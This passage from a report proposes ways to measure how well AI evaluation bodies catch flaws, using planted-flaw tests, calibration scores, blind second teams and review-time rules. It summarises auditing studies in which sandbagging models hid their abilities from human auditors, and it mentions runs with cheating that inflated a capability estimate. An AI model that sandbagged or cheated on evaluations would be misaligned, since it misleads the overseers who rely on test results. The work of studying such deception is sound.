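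Scores that were still rising when testing ended are only lower limits, so the share of tests with such scores is a better measure than total hours or tokens, which would not show whether the evaluators had stopped too early. Reports should also give the share of successful runs that a person checked. OpenAI notes that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers had removed the runs with cheating.

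An evaluator who puts far more resources into an attack than any plausible criminal could will overstate the danger, so the evaluator should state in the report whose resources the test imitates.

### Why outcomes alone are not enough

An evaluation body may see too few flawed models in a year to be judged reliably by the most natural measure, which is whether the models it clears turn out to be safe. If it tests 40 models a year and 5 per cent have a serious flaw, it will see only about two flawed models a year, and in roughly one year out of eight it will see none.

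If serious flaws occur about twice a year on average, a body that catches 80 per cent of them would miss none in 67 per cent of years, and one that catches only half would still miss none in 36 per cent. A year with no missed flaws is therefore weak evidence of good work. Twenty flaws would be enough for a rough estimate of the body's catch rate, but they would take ten years to accumulate, and by then the models, the methods and most of the staff would be different.

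Missed flaws can also take a long time to surface. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but staff didn't find it until August, so a body that stopped recording cases after six months would have missed it. Each missed flaw deserves an inquiry because a single case can reveal a good deal about what went wrong, but two cases a year are too few to calculate a reliable rate.

### Planted flaws

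Airport security has the same difficulty, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many airports use X-ray software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into images of ordinary bags, a technique called threat image projection. The screener learns afterwards whether they caught the fake. Inspectors also send people through checkpoints with hidden items, which tests the whole checkpoint as well as the person at the screen. In 2015, American news media reported that undercover testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts.

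An outside group could train a hidden flaw into some copies of a model, leave other copies clean, and give both to the evaluators. If the evaluators find 16 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 94 per cent. That is enough to identify a bad evaluator but too imprecise to rank two decent ones. If they find 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent between two years, the group would need to plant about 80 flaws in each year.

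The clean copies matter as much as the doctored ones because they are used to measure false alarms. Suppose the body catches 80 per cent of flaws and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models. If two of 40 real models were flawed, it would give on average 1.6 correct warnings and 3.8 false ones. Most of its warnings would be wrong, and developers could legitimately complain about delay.

People also miss less when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Evaluators who know that half of the test models are doctored will probably do better than in their ordinary work, so the doctored models should arrive unannounced among real ones. This is harder than in airport screening, because an evaluator sees few models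 and usually knows where they came from. Slipping a few doctored transcripts into a large batch would take less work and be easier to disguise, but it would test only how well evaluators read transcripts.

### Searches for known hidden flaws

Researchers have already run several exercises of this kind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied "sandbagging", in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained any of the five.

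| Exercise | Auditor | Planted flaws found | Clean models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, after 160 person-hours | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, after 80 more | Human team, now allowed to train the models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic chat tools | Automated auditor | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
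| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Automated auditor | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |

After 160 hours, the auditors in the sandbagging exercise were confident that only one of the five models was fit for release, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers. They had relied heavily on transcripts, where harmless oddities such as double negatives looked suspicious. In the next 80 hours they could train the models, and training on a single correct example of a task restored a sandbagger's full performance. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but lost confidence in their correct judgement about the other.

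This exercise offers some of the most direct evidence that short tests miss flaws. The auditors ran out of time before trying the training method on hacking tasks, or on one of the clean models at all. Later analysis suggests that these tests would probably have exposed the second sandbagger and cleared that model. But Taylor and colleagues warn that success after the answers are known is weak evidence of what the team would have achieved in the game. The improvement came from a better method as well as extra hours, so another 80 hours of reading transcripts might have achieved little.

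*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection rate of three out of three, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment. That result is also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent.

The largest of these exercises shows how much a detection rate depends on the choice of flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, across 56 models. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right, which is a generous standard. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example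 conversations. A body that plants its own flaws could therefore raise its detection rate by choosing flaws that are easier to find.

Different tools also found different behaviours. When the auditor read summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, it recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. On a behaviour concerning animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37 with the summaries. An evaluator that uses one tool for everything may cover every risk area on a checklist and still have large gaps in what it can detect.

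Repeating an investigation can also help. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Another agent solved a harder case 13 per cent of the time in single investigations and 42 per cent of the time when the researchers pooled findings from many investigations.

### Confidence and second teams

Planted-flaw tests can show whether evaluators are as accurate as they think. A common method is to take each stated probability of a flaw, subtract 1 if the model is flawed or 0 if it is clean, and square the result. The average of these squares is the confidence error. A perfect score is 0, and an evaluator who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

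The auditors in the sandbagging exercise had a squared error of 0.63 after the first phase and 0.45 after the second, so they would have done better to say 50 per cent about every model. The rules explain part of this. To win, the team had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90 per cent, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence. This threshold distorted the stated probabilities, much as a deadline can distort a review. Scoring by squared error avoids this problem because evaluators get the best expected score by giving an honest probability.

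A blind second team can check real models, where nobody knows the right answer. But the plain rate of agreement between the two teams is a poor measure, because if 5 per cent of models are flawed, a team that clears every model will agree with a perfect team 95 per cent of the time.

Comparing the individual problems each team finds is more useful. Suppose one team finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The first team has found 8 of the second team's 10, so if the teams work independently, it has probably found about 80% of all the problems, which suggests a total of 12 / 0.8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to miss the same problems and the estimate will be too low, so the second team should choose its own methods.

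### Rules that protect depth

Good performance measures will not help evaluators who have no time to do the work. A minimum period of access, like those in the European code and Senator Warner's bills, would give them some time, though a finished model may have to wait for release. If a developer needs two weeks to prepare a launch anyway, a minimum of 20 working days adds about two more. The wait need not be endless, because the period ends on a known date whether or not the evaluators have finished.

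If evaluators face a time limit, the clock should stop while the developer owes them documents or a working connection, so that slow replies do not use up the review time. The European Medicines Agency already excludes the time a drug company spends answering questions from its 210-day limit. Developers may fear that evaluators will ask trivial questions to gain time. At the EPA, suspensions kept months of waiting out of the official record. It would help to agree before testing starts on what justifies a pause, and to publish the review time both with and without pauses.

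Evaluators also need a standard verdict of "not enough time to judge". Apollo Research in effect gave one on Claude Opus 4.6, and making it routine would make it less awkward to give. However, a timid evaluator could use it to avoid ever reaching a conclusion, and a product that needs approval for release could then wait indefinitely. Evaluators should therefore have to name the missing tests, say how many days they would take, and give a final verdict once they have had those days. A body that often uses this verdict after long periods of access probably has an internal problem.

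Funders will still want to see how long reviews take. A target, such as completing 90 per cent of reviews within 20 days, would invite the same bunching as the FDA's deadlines. Publishing the median review time, the age of every open case, and the time within which nine in ten reviews finish would show delays without encouraging bunching. This would put less pressure on a slow body, which will worry developers. Requiring a public explanation for any case open longer than, say, 60 working days would restore some of that pressure.

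Random second reviews would take more work. A body that evaluates 40 models and repeats one evaluation in ten would do four full repeats, which would take about a tenth of its testing time. The proposal for a quick second look at drugs approved in December would keep those drugs off the market until the look was finished, but AI evaluators could do most second reviews after launch. That would keep the delay small, although any warning would also come later. The body has to choose the cases at random, because managers who pick them may avoid the embarrassing ones.

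Finally, staff appraisals should not count cases per person or, as happened at the EPA, mark people down for delays caused by scientific disagreement. Managers could instead read a sample of each evaluator's work and use case counts only to plan staffing. This would make idle staff harder to spot and take up senior people's time. But an evaluator who takes twice as long as a colleague may be finding more problems, which a case count would not show.

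### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Evaluators can avoid the launch deadline by reviewing a company's safety case at another time. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

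In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

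Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

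In a review published in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarized a staff survey. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but further evidence had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. A record of only whether METR agreed would have left out nearly all of this, so a review body should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the evidence.

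Separating reviews from launches also has a drawback. METR published the October review 97 days after 15 July, the cutoff for models covered by the risk report, and Mythos 5.1 was released in between. A review that finds a serious problem in a model already in use may lead to better safeguards, but it cannot prevent the first harm.

More access does not automatically make a review easier to trust. In October, a METR team became embedded evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR had extensive private data on automated research when it reached its findings in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already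 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent. METR has gone some way towards this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reviewed both the original and revised versions of the February risk report and, as METR (2026) describes, of an earlier report on sabotage.

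*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's reviews do not amount to oversight. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's willingness to criticise the reports it reviews is evidence against the concern that it is too friendly. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a harder problem, because no performance measure can stop a company from dismissing an evaluator that does its job well.

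### A worked scorecard

The following scorecard is this report's own proposal, and all its figures are invented. An imaginary body tests 40 real models a year. An outside group also sends it 20 copies with planted flaws and 20 clean ones. Testing these copies would take about 1,900 hours, roughly one person's working year, at the 48 person-hours per model that auditors had in the sandbagging exercise. Thorough testing would take longer.

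The second column of the table shows an ordinary year. The other two show what might happen if managers rushed tests to raise the count, or told staff to flag anything doubtful so that nobody could accuse them of missing a flaw. The confidence error is calculated as if staff put the chance of a flaw at 90 per cent when they flag a model and 10 per cent when they clear it.

| Measure | Ordinary year | Rushed tests | Flagging anything doubtful |
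|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of real models | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Median working days to report | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Working days within which nine in ten finish | 28 | 10 | 28 |
| Risk areas examined in depth, out of 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Tests with scores still rising at the end | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| Verdicts of "not enough time to judge" | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Planted flaws found, out of 20 | 16 | 9 | 19 |
| Clean copies flagged, out of 20 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
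| Confidence error | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Problems the first team found, out of all that either team found in second reviews | 12 of 14 | 6 of 13 | 14 of 15 |
| Missed flaws that came to light within a year | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports with important evidence redacted | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A funder who saw only the first three rows would reward the rushed year, which had 50% more evaluations in less than half the time. The later rows show the loss of depth. The drop in planted flaws found, from 16 to 9, is barely statistically significant, so managers could attribute it to bad luck if it were the only evidence. Bad luck is a much less convincing explanation when the first team also missed 7 of the 13 problems in the second reviews and most scores were still rising when testing stopped.

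Flagging anything doubtful gives the body its best detection rate of the three years, with no missed flaws. But it now also flags 13 of 20 clean copies. At that rate, about 25 of the 38 sound models it tests in a year would receive a false warning, and developers would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Its confidence error is also worse than if it had made the same guess every time.

The rows should not be added into a single score, because managers could then offset missed flaws with extra output. Even with separate rows, staff who recognise the planted copies could review those carefully and rush everything else. The body's time records would give some warning of this. If staff spent 60 hours on each copy and 35 on each comparable real model, the detection rate would overstate how well the body does its ordinary reviews.
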